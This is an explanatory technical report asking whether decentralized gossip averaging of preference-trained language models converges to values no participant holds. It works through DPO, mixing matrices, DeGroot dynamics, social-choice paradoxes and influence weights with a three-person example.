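# Does Gossip-Based Preference Learning Converge to Values Nobody Holds?

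## What is gossip-style preference learning?

Gossip-style preference learning trains AI models on people's judgements without gathering those judgements in one place. Each participant, which may be a person, an institution or a device, trains its own copy of a model on the preferences it holds. At regular intervals, it replaces that copy with a weighted average of its own model and its neighbours' models, a step called gossip averaging. There is no central server, and participants exchange models only with their neighbours, but what one participant's model has learned still spreads across the whole network, one link per round of averaging.

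Most developers of language models instead collect judgements from many people, pool them and train one model on the pool. Pooling also settles disagreements, but only once, before the developer optimises the model. In gossip-style learning, participants keep revising their preferences towards one another, and *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) notes that "the reconciling happens through the updating itself". Nobody writes down a rule for combining the preferences, so one has to work through the updates to find out where the group ends up and whose preferences the end point reflects.

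### Learning from pairs of answers

Gossip-style preference learning uses data made up of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two answers, and a mark showing which answer someone preferred. Suppose a user asks at what dose a common painkiller becomes dangerous. One answer refuses, and the other gives the dose with a warning. A cautious participant marks the refusal, and a permissive one marks the answer that gives the dose. Neither has to explain the choice or give it a numerical score.

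Learning from such marks requires an assumption about how people produce them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank chess players. It gives every answer a hidden score and makes the probability of preferring one answer a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

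Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability.

The formula has a single score function, so it treats disagreement between people as noise. If one person picks the refusal nine times in ten, another picks it once in ten, and the data contains equal numbers of pairs from each, the best-fitting score difference is zero, even though neither person is indifferent. Central training can therefore also learn values that nobody holds, which is the problem this report examines in gossip.

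The older way to use the scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer first fits a separate reward model to the pairs, then trains the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for straying from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The best solution to the penalised problem has a known form, and turning that form around expresses the score through the language model's own probabilities:

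$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. What remains of each score is the first term on the right; call it $s(y)$. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula yields the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which training then makes as small as it can on average over all pairs:

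$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected one is $y_l$ (the loser). $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a fixed model that DPO compares the trained model to. The number $\beta$ determines how far the model has to move from the reference to express a given strength of preference, and a smaller $\beta$ requires a larger move.

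The two models are usually identical at the start, so the fraction inside $s$ equals 1 for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket comes to 0.139 and the loss falls to about 0.626. Each training step follows the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Rafailov and colleagues interpret the step as raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of rejected ones, with the most weight on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

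### Central, federated and decentralized training

The example used throughout has three people, Ana, Ben and Chen, who each have a view on how readily an assistant should refuse a risky request, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Ana says 0.1, Ben 0.2 and Chen 0.9. In this example, one number stands in for the millions or billions of parameters in a real model.

In central training, all three hand over their preference pairs and a developer trains one model on them. In federated training, they keep their pairs and share trained models instead. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) set out the standard method, in which a server sends out the current model, each client trains it on its own data, and the server averages the models that come back, normally weighting each by the amount of data it was trained on. If the three hold equal amounts,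 the average of their starting values is 0.4. If Chen holds 60% of the pairs and the others 20% each, it is 0.6.

Several groups have built preference learning on this pattern. In *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025), human feedback shapes the rewards on each client's own machine, and only model updates reach the server. In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), each client trains a selector that picks the better of two answers. The server averages the selectors, uses the result to label new pairs of answers, and runs DPO on those pairs.

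Decentralized training removes the central server, and each participant averages its model with its neighbours' models. The method behind today's versions came out of network engineering. In *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used averaging between neighbours to reduce congestion at the central server, and made training up to ten times faster on slow networks. They did not design the method to settle disagreements between people.

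### One round with Ana, Ben and Chen

Put the three on a line with Ben in the middle, so that Ana and Chen never exchange anything directly. The mixing matrix $W$ records how much weight each person gives to each model:

| | Ana's model | Ben's model | Chen's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Ben | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chen | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

These numbers are Metropolis weights, a common choice that the survey *Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints* (2026) describes. Two neighbours give each other a weight of 1/(1 + n), where n is the larger of their neighbour counts, and everyone gives the remaining weight to their own model. Ben has two neighbours, so each of his links gets 1/3.

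Every row sums to 1, so each new model is a weighted average. Every column also sums to 1, which makes the matrix doubly stochastic. A column shows how much weight one person's model receives from everyone in the group, including that person. When every column sums to 1, averaging leaves the group mean unchanged. After one round of mixing, Ana is at 0.133, Ben at 0.4 and Chen at 0.667, and the mean is still 0.4. If each person had instead taken the plain average of all the models within reach, the rows would still sum to 1 but Ben's column would not, and the mean would have fallen to 0.367.

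Decentralized DPO adds training to the mixing. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, write the update for participant $i$ in round $t$ as

$$\theta_i^{(t+1)} = \sum_{j} W_{ij}\,\theta_j^{(t)} \;-\; \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}^i_{\text{DPO}}\big(\theta_i^{(t)}\big)$$

The sum is the mixing step: take the neighbours' models and one's own, and average them with the weights in row $i$. The second term is a step of size $\eta$ down the gradient of the DPO loss on the participant's own pairs, which never leave home. Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, who analyses when this procedure converges, lists the operations in the same order. In both versions the participant works out the gradient at its old model and applies it to the mixed one. (Both papers slip on a sign when they print the gradient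 itself; the formula of Rafailov and colleagues is the one to use.)

The example is easier to work through if the DPO loss is replaced with half the squared distance from a person's own value, and $\eta$ is 0.1. In the first round every gradient is zero, because all three people start at their own values. In the second, Ben mixes 0.133, 0.4 and 0.667 and gets 0.4 again. His gradient moves him back by a tenth of the gap between 0.4 and his own value of 0.2, so he ends the round at 0.38. From then on, training pulls the three back toward their own values as mixing draws them together.

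Unlike other losses, DPO also requires each participant to have a reference model. If Ana and Chen measure change against different references, identical models can have different implied scores. Jiang and colleagues call this reference drift, and it is harder to prevent when no server can send everyone the same reference.

### The case for doing without a server

Jiang and colleagues argue for moving preference learning out of the data centre, using federated or decentralized methods, on grounds of privacy, pluralism and robustness.

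They also point out that a preference can reveal a great deal of private information. A doctor's rating of a diagnostic answer may be tied to a patient's record, and a lawyer's rating to privileged advice. European data protection law limits how much data an organisation may collect and what it may reuse the data for, and American health privacy law covers ratings made in clinics. They acknowledge that whether central collection breaks these rules depends on details such as consent and de-identification. Keeping the preference pairs local helps, but it is only a partial solution. Fan and colleagues note that formal privacy guarantees, or protection against attacks that infer data from model updates, need further measures such as adding calibrated noise. Gossip also changes who receives a user's model, because Ana's model goes to Ben, whereas a federated system would send it to a server.

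The pluralism argument starts with the people who label data today. According to the studies that Jiang and colleagues cite, English-speaking, Western and high-income views dominate the pools because companies recruit and pay annotators centrally. If training could happen anywhere, a rural hospital in Kenya or a legal clinic in Bangladesh could contribute its judgements without giving up control of its data. More groups could then take part, but it is less clear that the model would represent their views, because averaging can cancel them out. Jiang and colleagues say that when clients rank the same answers in opposite orders, federated averaging produces "a global model that satisfies no client well". They propose keeping some of the diversity, for instance through personal add-ons to a shared model, and add that central training usually resolves such conflicts in favour of the majority.

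The argument for robustness is that one successful poisoning attack on a central dataset can corrupt every model built from it, while an attacker in a distributed system controls only a local contribution, and careful averaging can limit the damage. This seems too optimistic for gossip, where contributions do not stay local. Chen's value reaches Ana in two rounds although the two never communicate directly. The argument for scalability is stronger, because each new participant brings computing power as well as data.

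Jiang and colleagues argue that research on gossip-style preference learning should begin now, even though central training works, because the conditions central training works under are already changing. Regulators are taking more action against AI companies, models are moving into medicine and law, and the demand for annotation is outgrowing central pipelines. Research infrastructure also takes years to build. These are good reasons to fund research, but not reasons for a hospital to adopt the method this year.

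Another objection is the amount of data each client must send. Sending a full 70-billion-parameter model would take about 280 gigabytes per client per round, which Jiang and colleagues accept is impractical. They instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains two thin tables of numbers whose product is added to a large table in the model. For a 768 by 768 table, the thin ones can hold 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they put the traffic at about 670 megabytes per round, which institutions with good connections can manage. (That is roughly 40 times less than sending the full model, not the 2,000 times less they give elsewhere in the paper.) In gossip, traffic also grows with the number of neighbours, so Ben's is twice Ana's.

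Work on pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from bulk text, suggests that computing and communication are no longer the main obstacles. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) used gossip averaging to train language models of up to a billion parameters over slow connections. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, with an average of 17 peers contributing in each round. Neither project involved reconciling people's preferences.

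### How far practice has come

Tests of decentralized preference learning are much smaller. Jiang and colleagues used a GPT-2 model with about 16 million parameters and trained 4,096 of them, using 120 preference pairs in total and five simulated clients on a ring. Three clients drew mostly on a public set of judgements about an assistant's helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other two mostly on Reddit upvotes. The clients are therefore slices of two datasets, and some of their disagreement comes from differences in topic and format. Jiang and colleagues say the results are not evidence of readiness for deployment. Jiang ran a somewhat larger test, with a model of 82 million parameters and five agents holding 120 pairs each. In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) kept the model and the five agents but went back to using a server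 and gave every client a private adapter. They write that an intensive-care doctor and a casual user rating restaurant tips "have genuinely different preferences that should not be averaged away". All three papers come from the same group at Iowa State University.

Larger trials exist, but each lacks some part of the combination:

- *Finite-Time Global Optimality Convergence in Deep Neural Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) applied gossip to RLHF with models of 1.1 billion parameters. It had three participants, and gossip worked on their critics, the auxiliary networks that estimate how well a model is doing.
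- *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) went up to 100 simulated clients and 2 billion parameters, with a server. Half the clients held only judgements of helpfulness and half only judgements of harmlessness.
- *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) is closer to real disagreement, because its 34 clients correspond to actual human annotators with some 144,500 judgements between them. It too is federated.
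- *PEPPER* (2022) ran true gossip among as many as 1,000 simulated users, but to recommend films and places. It also steered users towards neighbours with similar tastes, which avoids much of the conflict.

No published trial has run gossip averaging on a language model with the preferences of more than five participants. For larger groups, the argument relies on mathematics and analogy with these related experiments.

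### Exchanging models and exchanging arguments

Participants can also share things other than parameters. *Sharing is Caring* (2025) describes a swarm in which nodes share the answers their models generate, and each node chooses which of them to train on. A human could in principle supply answers too.

Language models that exchange arguments are even further from gossip averaging. Several models discuss a question, and each may revise its view after reading the others' arguments. Their parameters usually stay fixed, and only their input text changes. The two kinds of system are easy to confuse because work on both uses the word "consensus". When Ben averages parameters, the matrix gives Chen's model a weight of exactly one third. When Ben's model reads an argument from Chen's, it may move a third of the way toward Chen's model's view, ignore the argument, or end up with a more extreme view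 than either model had before. Nobody sets a weight in advance, so researchers who want one have to estimate it from the models' behaviour. Theorems about $W$ apply to such a discussion only to the extent that experiments show the models acting as if they were averaging.

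## When is a learned value one that nobody holds?

Ana, Ben and Chen average 0.4, and none of them said 0.4. If that were enough for a value to be one that nobody holds, almost every average would qualify. People who worry about such values usually mean something more specific, and at least four tests could capture it:

- Match test: the result equals some participant's value, within a stated tolerance.
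- Hull test: the result lies in the convex hull of the participants' values, which is the set of all their weighted averages.
- Ranking test: the result puts the options in an order that at least one participant shares.
- Compromise test: every participant would take the result over what happens if the group fails to agree.

The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the participants' values, where the weights are zero or more and sum to 1. For the three refusal values, it is the range from 0.1 to 0.9. If the three people also had views on how many warnings an assistant should add, each person would be a point on a plane, and the hull would be the triangle between those points. A model can be within the range of answers on each question and still be outside the hull. For example, if one person wants no refusals and no warnings, (0, 0), and another wants the maximum of both, (1,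 1), a model at (1, 0) is within the range on both questions, but no weighted average of the two people's values produces it. Gossip averaging alone never leaves the hull, because an average of weighted averages is still a weighted average of the starting values.

The compromise test depends on what happens if the group rejects the compromise. If Ana can keep her own model, she has no reason to accept 0.4. The test makes sense when the group needs one shared model, as a hospital with a single assistant does. A natural fallback is then to draw lots for whose value everyone must use. If each person's dissatisfaction is the squared distance between the result and their own value, Ana's is 0.09 at 0.4 and would average 0.22 if they drew lots. For Ben the figures are 0.04 and 0.17, and for Chen 0.25 and 0.38, so all three prefer 0.4 to drawing lots.

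For the ranking test, let the options be assistants that refuse never (0), half the time (0.5) or always (1), and let people prefer whichever is closest to their own value. With a tolerance of 0.05 for a match, three possible results score as follows:

| Result | Match | Hull | Ranking | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (the mean) | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| 0.2 (Ben's value) | passes | passes | passes | fails |
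| 0 (never refuse) | fails | fails | passes | fails |

Ana and Ben rank the options never, half, always, and Chen ranks them in reverse. The mean ranks half first and never second, an order that none of them has. A model that never refuses is more extreme than anyone in the group, but it ranks the options as Ana and Ben do. Ben's value passes every test except the compromise test, which it fails because Chen would rather draw lots. No value that passes the match test in this group also passes the compromise test.

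### A first choice that nobody made

Suppose two people score three answers, A, B and C. One gives them 1, 0.6 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 0.6 and 1. The averages are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, so B ranks first although it is neither person's first choice. Each person still prefers B to the other's favourite and to a coin toss between A and C, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. If both had given B only 0.4, B would have had the lowest average, and both would have preferred the coin toss.

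Averaging finds the right compromise here because the scores record how much each person likes B. Preference pairs record only which of two answers each person chose. If both people always choose the answer they prefer, the pooled data splits evenly on every pair and gives no reason to choose B. B comes out ahead only if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, making more mistakes when two answers are close in score. B then beats each of A and C about 52% of the time.

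Central training tends towards such compromises too. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what the mathematical study of group decisions implies for training on human feedback. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. This favours answers that no subgroup strongly objects to. They note the classic complaint that it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

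The scores also have to be on comparable scales. If the first person multiplies every score by ten, the averages become 5, 3.3 and 0.5 and A wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) makes the general point that averages are meaningful only when the scale is not arbitrary. Averaging temperatures works because the result is the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. In DPO, $\beta$ sets the scale, so participants who mix their models have to agree on $\beta$ as well as on the reference model.

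Sometimes nobody would accept the middle option. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two drinkers, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. In each trial, one of them compared two cups at random temperatures, and the dataset did not record who made the comparison. A model that assumed a single drinker learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither enjoys.

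Dumoulin and colleagues produced the same effect in a language model. They tuned it on 32,768 pairs of sentences, using one synthetic annotator that favoured sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and another that favoured 30 to 50. The tuned model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's own model did. When they used a single synthetic annotator that favoured both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. They had separated the two drinkers' tastes without knowing who made each choice, but the same method failed on the language model.

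Lukewarm coffee is within the hull, and each drinker prefers it to the other's favourite, just as with answer B. The best choice depends on how good the middle option is. If a lukewarm cup is worth 0.1 to both drinkers, they should toss a coin, and if it is worth 0.6, they should share it. If people always mark what they prefer, both cases produce the same preference pairs. Everyone prefers the average to drawing lots when dissatisfaction grows ever faster with distance, as squared distance does. Drawing lots can be better when even a small departure spoils the result. In the painkiller example, an answer that hints at a dangerous dose without naming it may be too much for the cautious participant and useless to the permissive one.

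The ranking test has a problem even without averages. If three people rank the answers A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains that no reward model can represent such a cycle, because scores always put the answers in an order. Any ranking that a model learns from these three people, even one that one of them holds, will contradict at least one majority.

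### Consistent judges, inconsistent court

Each person's values are also connected to one another, and combining the values of a group can break those connections. For example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant broke it (Q).

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
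| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. No judge holds the majority's position, and none could hold it without contradiction. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the position is also outside the convex hull of the judges' answers. The first answer plus the second minus the third equals 1 for each judge, and therefore for every weighted average of the judges, but it equals 2 for the majority.

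Replacing majority voting with another procedure doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, consider any group of two or more people who judge at least P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". They assume that each person's judgments are complete (the person accepts every proposition or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the person also accepts whatever follows). Their theorem is that no procedure can guarantee group judgments with these same properties while meeting three conditions:

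- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which set of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what people think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The judges' table is enough to prove the theorem for a group of three. Anonymity and systematicity mean that whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many members support it. P, Q and the negation of "P and Q" have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", and deductive closure then requires it to accept P, which contradicts the assumption that it accepts none of the three.

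List and Pettit consider the ways around this problem, and each has a drawback. The court could vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion, but this gives up systematicity and can produce a decision that everyone opposes. In one of their examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to make the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these premises, so all three vote against the sacrifice. But every premise has a two-to-one majority, so a vote on the premises commits them to making it.

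A group can also let one person decide, which gives up anonymity, or accept only what everyone accepts, which leaves many questions open. It gives up the least when its members can be ordered from left to right so that the supporters of each proposition are all on one side of its opponents. If the number of members is odd, majority voting then returns the judgments of the person in the middle, so the result is consistent and somebody holds it. The three judges cannot be ordered this way.

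### Which rules averaging preserves

Gossip averaging works with numbers, so the theorem about yes-or-no judgments does not apply to it directly. The three judges average 2/3 on P, 2/3 on Q and 1/3 on "P and Q". Each judge's number for "P and Q" equals their number for P times their number for Q, but this does not hold for the averages, since 2/3 times 2/3 is 4/9, not 1/3.

Averaging preserves linear rules, in which people only multiply their values by fixed numbers and add them up. Suppose every participant's values satisfy $ax_i + by_i + cz_i = d$. With weights $w_i$ that sum to 1,

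$$a\bar{x} + b\bar{y} + c\bar{z} = \sum_i w_i\,(ax_i + by_i + cz_i) = \sum_i w_i\, d = d$$

where the bars mark weighted averages. This is why the rule "first plus second minus third equals 1" survived above. Upper and lower limits on such sums survive too. A product has no such protection, because the average of the products differs from the product of the averages:

$$\sum_i w_i x_i y_i - \bar{x}\,\bar{y} = \sum_i w_i\,(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})$$

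The right-hand side is the covariance of the two values across participants, which is zero if the values are uncorrelated. For the judges it is −1/9, because each judge who doubts one premise accepts the other.

Dietrich and List give an example in which nobody could dismiss the discrepancy as a matter of interpretation. Three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, and all agree that GDP is the product of the other two. Their average estimates are €103,000 and 30 million workers, which implies a GDP of €3,090 billion, but their average estimate of GDP is about €3,016 billion. Medians are inconsistent too, since they imply a GDP of €2,756 billion while the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Dietrich and List also prove an impossibility theorem that covers numerical answers, under different conditions. One condition is that the result shouldn't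 change when somebody adopts it as their own view. Averaging violates this too, since if Ben moved from 0.2 to the group's mean of 0.4, the mean would rise to 0.47.

For the judges, breaking the product rule may be harmless. Their averages are coherent as probabilities, with a 2/3 chance of a contract, a 2/3 chance of a breach and a 1/3 chance of both. The product rule would hold only if the two events were independent. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, note that linear averaging generally fails to preserve independence even when every individual accepts it, but they question whether it should, because the independence may be accidental. But a deployed model eventually has to act. If a developer turns everything above 1/2 into a yes, the court's contradiction returns, with a yes to the contract, a yes to the breach and a no to both together. An assistant built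 this way could classify a request as dangerous, judge that the user has no good reason for it, and still not refuse, even though every participant would refuse whenever both were true.

### Is such a value a defect?

The case for compromise values starts with everyday practice. If a union asks for a 5% rise, the employer offers 2% and they settle on 3.5%, nobody objects that 3.5% was neither side's position. Averaging scores also respects unanimity. If everyone scores one answer above another, every weighted average does too, so the group never ends up with an answer when another would suit everyone better. Economists call this the Pareto condition. Copying one participant's scores meets it as well, so it shows only that averages are permissible. The argument that everyone may prefer the average to drawing lots is a better reason to choose them. (Both arguments concern averages of scores,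 and averaging the parameters of neural networks need not have the same effect.)

Preference pairs determine a person's scores only up to an added constant, so many sets of scores fit the same pairs. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), a weighted sum is the only way to combine people's scores that leads to the same best model whichever set one uses.

One objection is that nobody endorses the result. Dietrich and List distinguish a compromise, in which people keep their own opinions and use the collective one when acting for the group, from a consensus, in which they adopt the collective opinion as their own. Gossip mixes the two, because Ana's model ends up at the group's value of 0.4 while Ana may still think 0.1. She can defend 0.4 as the outcome of a fair procedure, but not on its merits. This seems acceptable for a hospital's shared assistant, but less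 so for a model that Ana regards as her own.

Procedural fairness is also a poor defence on questions of fact. Dietrich and List argue that if three experts each put the chance of an event at 0.9 from separate evidence, the group should put it higher than 0.9. Starting from even odds, combining their evidence gives 0.999, which is outside the hull, and the experts should welcome that result. Judgments about a risky request mix facts, such as which dose is dangerous, with preferences about how much risk to accept, so the hull test is reasonable only for the preferences.

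The objection from coherence is stronger. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes conditional preferences, such as for behaviour that people want only on request. Pooling marks on pairs of answers can lose these conditions. A model at 0.4 might refuse four risky requests in ten more or less at random, following no principle, whereas Ana and Chen each have reasons for refusing some requests and answering others.

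A shared model also serves some people worse than others. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that someone in the minority on formality, level of detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. Passing the hull test does not help this person. Passing the compromise test might, but only if the alternative is drawing lots. If people can have different models, the minority has little reason to accept the shared one.

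Preference learning can use several reward functions instead of one for everyone. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a small set of internally consistent reward functions that together reproduce the disagreement in the data, with a separate language model trained on each. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) learns a reward model for each person or each cluster of similar people. One person rarely supplies enough preference pairs to train a model well, so the per-person method learns a shared representation from everyone's data and fits only a small set of parameters for each person. Clustering also needs less data from each person, but it averages away the differences within a cluster.

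## Where does repeated averaging settle, and whose values count most?

If a group does want one shared model, its members need to know how much each person's values will count in it. Pure averaging is the easiest case to analyse. Participants train their models once, on their own preferences, and from then on they only mix those models. The starting values and the mixing matrix determine the outcome.

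### The DeGroot model

Write the participants' values in round $t$ as a column $x(t)$. Each round of averaging multiplies this column by the mixing matrix:

$$x(t+1) = W\,x(t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x(t) = W^t\,x(0)$$

This is the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974 as a way for experts to merge their probability estimates. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) traces a special case of it to the social psychologist John French, who wanted to measure how much power each member has over a group's eventual opinion. A value can be a single number or a model's whole list of parameters, because averaging treats each parameter separately.

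Everyone is guaranteed to end up at the same value if the network is connected and the process doesn't cycle. In a connected network, every participant can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries. If Ana, Ben and Chen gave their own models no weight, the process would cycle. Ana and Chen would each copy Ben, and Ben would take the average of Ana and Chen. Their values would go from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, then to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, and would alternate between the last two states forever, because influence can only return to its starting point in an even number of rounds. A connected network can't cycle if at least one participant gives their own model some weight.

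Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain why the group then has to agree. As long as people disagree, someone with the lowest value listens to someone with a higher one and moves up, and someone with the highest value moves down, so the gap between the extremes shrinks over time.

A group can also agree when influence runs in only one direction, but then some people's values don't affect the result. Suppose Ana and Ben average only with each other, while Chen averages with Ben. All three end up at 0.15, and Chen's 0.9 has no effect. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, if everyone gives some weight to their own model, the group reaches agreement from any starting values if and only if at least one participant can influence everyone else, directly or indirectly. Only the starting values of participants who can do this affect the result.

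### Influence weights

The value on which the group agrees is a weighted sum of the starting values:

$$x_\infty = c_1 x_1(0) + c_2 x_2(0) + \dots + c_n x_n(0)$$

The influence weights $c_i$ are zero or more and sum to 1. Golub and Jackson find them with a short argument. If the group runs one round of averaging and then starts counting, it still ends up in the same place. So $c\,x = c\,W x$ for every possible set of starting values $x$, which requires

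$$c = c\,W, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c_j = \sum_i c_i W_{ij}$$

A row of numbers that $W$ leaves unchanged in this way is a left eigenvector of $W$ with eigenvalue 1. A participant's influence is the total weight that people give to that participant's model, with each person's weight multiplied by their own influence. Google's PageRank ranks websites on a similar principle. In *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, Golub (2025) notes that a single link from a very influential participant can make somebody influential.

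Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen each take the plain average of all the models within reach, a rule called equal averaging below. Ana averages two models (her own and Ben's), Ben averages three, and Chen averages two. The influence weights are 2/7 for Ana, 3/7 for Ben and 2/7 for Chen. To check Ben's, add up what he receives: half of Ana's 2/7, a third of his own 3/7 and half of Chen's 2/7, which makes 1/7 + 1/7 + 1/7. The group settles at

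$$\tfrac{2}{7}(0.1) + \tfrac{3}{7}(0.2) + \tfrac{2}{7}(0.9) \approx 0.371$$

When all links are mutual and everyone splits their attention equally among their neighbours, a participant's influence is proportional to their number of neighbours, as Golub and Jackson note. Here each person also counts as their own neighbour, so the shares of influence are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7.

### Why the result stays in the hull but rarely matches anyone

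Everyone's values stay in the convex hull of the starting values after each round of averaging. The entries of $W$ are zero or more and each row sums to 1, so every new value is a weighted average of the starting values. The limit is also in the hull, because the hull includes its boundary and a sequence of points inside it therefore cannot converge to a point outside it.

When values are single numbers, this means that the lowest value in the group never falls and the highest never rises.

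The proof needs weights that aren't negative. *Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints* notes that a group can still converge to its mean with some negative weights, but it may leave the hull on the way. For example, suppose each link on the line has weight 0.6, which leaves Ben with −0.2 for his own model. If Ana and Chen start at 0.9 and Ben at 0.1, Ben jumps to 1.06 in the first round, which is off the scale. The proof also needs exact messages. According to the tutorial, the group's average drifts in an unbounded random walk if random noise enters every round, for instance because participants compress their models before sending them. After enough rounds, the average can end up outside the hull even if the noise averages zero.

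Within the hull, the result almost never equals anyone's starting value. If everyone has some influence and people disagree, it lies strictly between the lowest and highest values. It equals Ben's value only if he started exactly at the weighted average of the other two, which is 0.5 if Ana starts at 0.1, Chen starts at 0.9, and they have equal influence.

Allowing a tolerance makes matches more common, and in a large group somebody will probably be close to the average on any one question. As the number of questions grows, it becomes much less likely that anyone is close on all of them. Suppose 1,000 people give answers that are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and unrelated across questions. The mean on each question is about 0.5, and a tenth of the group is within 0.05 of it. About 100 people would match the mean on one question and about one would match it on three, while the chance that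 anyone matches it on six is about one in a thousand. Real preferences are correlated, so matches would be more common, but an assistant model has to settle far more than six questions.

### Destination and speed

With a doubly stochastic mixing matrix, every column sums to 1, so equal influence weights of $1/n$ satisfy $c = cW$. The group always settles at its mean, whatever the shape of the network. Ana, Ben and Chen end at 0.4 with Metropolis weights, and would do so in any seating order. With equal averaging, the order matters:

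| Weights | Person in the middle | Result | Slowest disagreement left after each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis | anyone | 0.4 | 2/3 |
| Equal averaging | Ana | 0.357 | 1/2 |
| Equal averaging | Ben | 0.371 | 1/2 |
| Equal averaging | Chen | 0.471 | 1/2 |

Moving Chen into the middle raises the result by 0.1, although nobody has changed their mind. (Experiments on language models that exchange arguments suggest that the network matters much less there.)

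The last column concerns speed. Averaging shrinks some patterns of disagreement without changing their shape, and the factor by which each shrinks is an eigenvalue of $W$. With Metropolis weights and Ben in the middle, one such pattern has Ana below the mean, Chen equally far above it, and Ben exactly on it. Each round shrinks this pattern to two thirds of its size. In another, Ana and Chen are on one side of the mean and Ben is on the other, and a single round removes it completely. The spectral gap, here 1/3, is 1 minus the largest of these factors, ignoring signs and excluding the eigenvalue 1 that belongs to full agreement. The distance between Ana and Chen after $t$ rounds is $0.8 \times (2/3)^t$, so they need 11 rounds to come within 0.01 of each other, compared with 7 under equal averaging.

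Averaging can preserve the mean without being slower. The tutorial describes how to search for the fastest weights with standard optimisation software. On this line, the fastest mean-preserving choice gives every link a weight of 1/2, so Ben ignores his own model and averages Ana's and Chen's. This also halves the slowest disagreement each round, and the group still ends up at 0.4.

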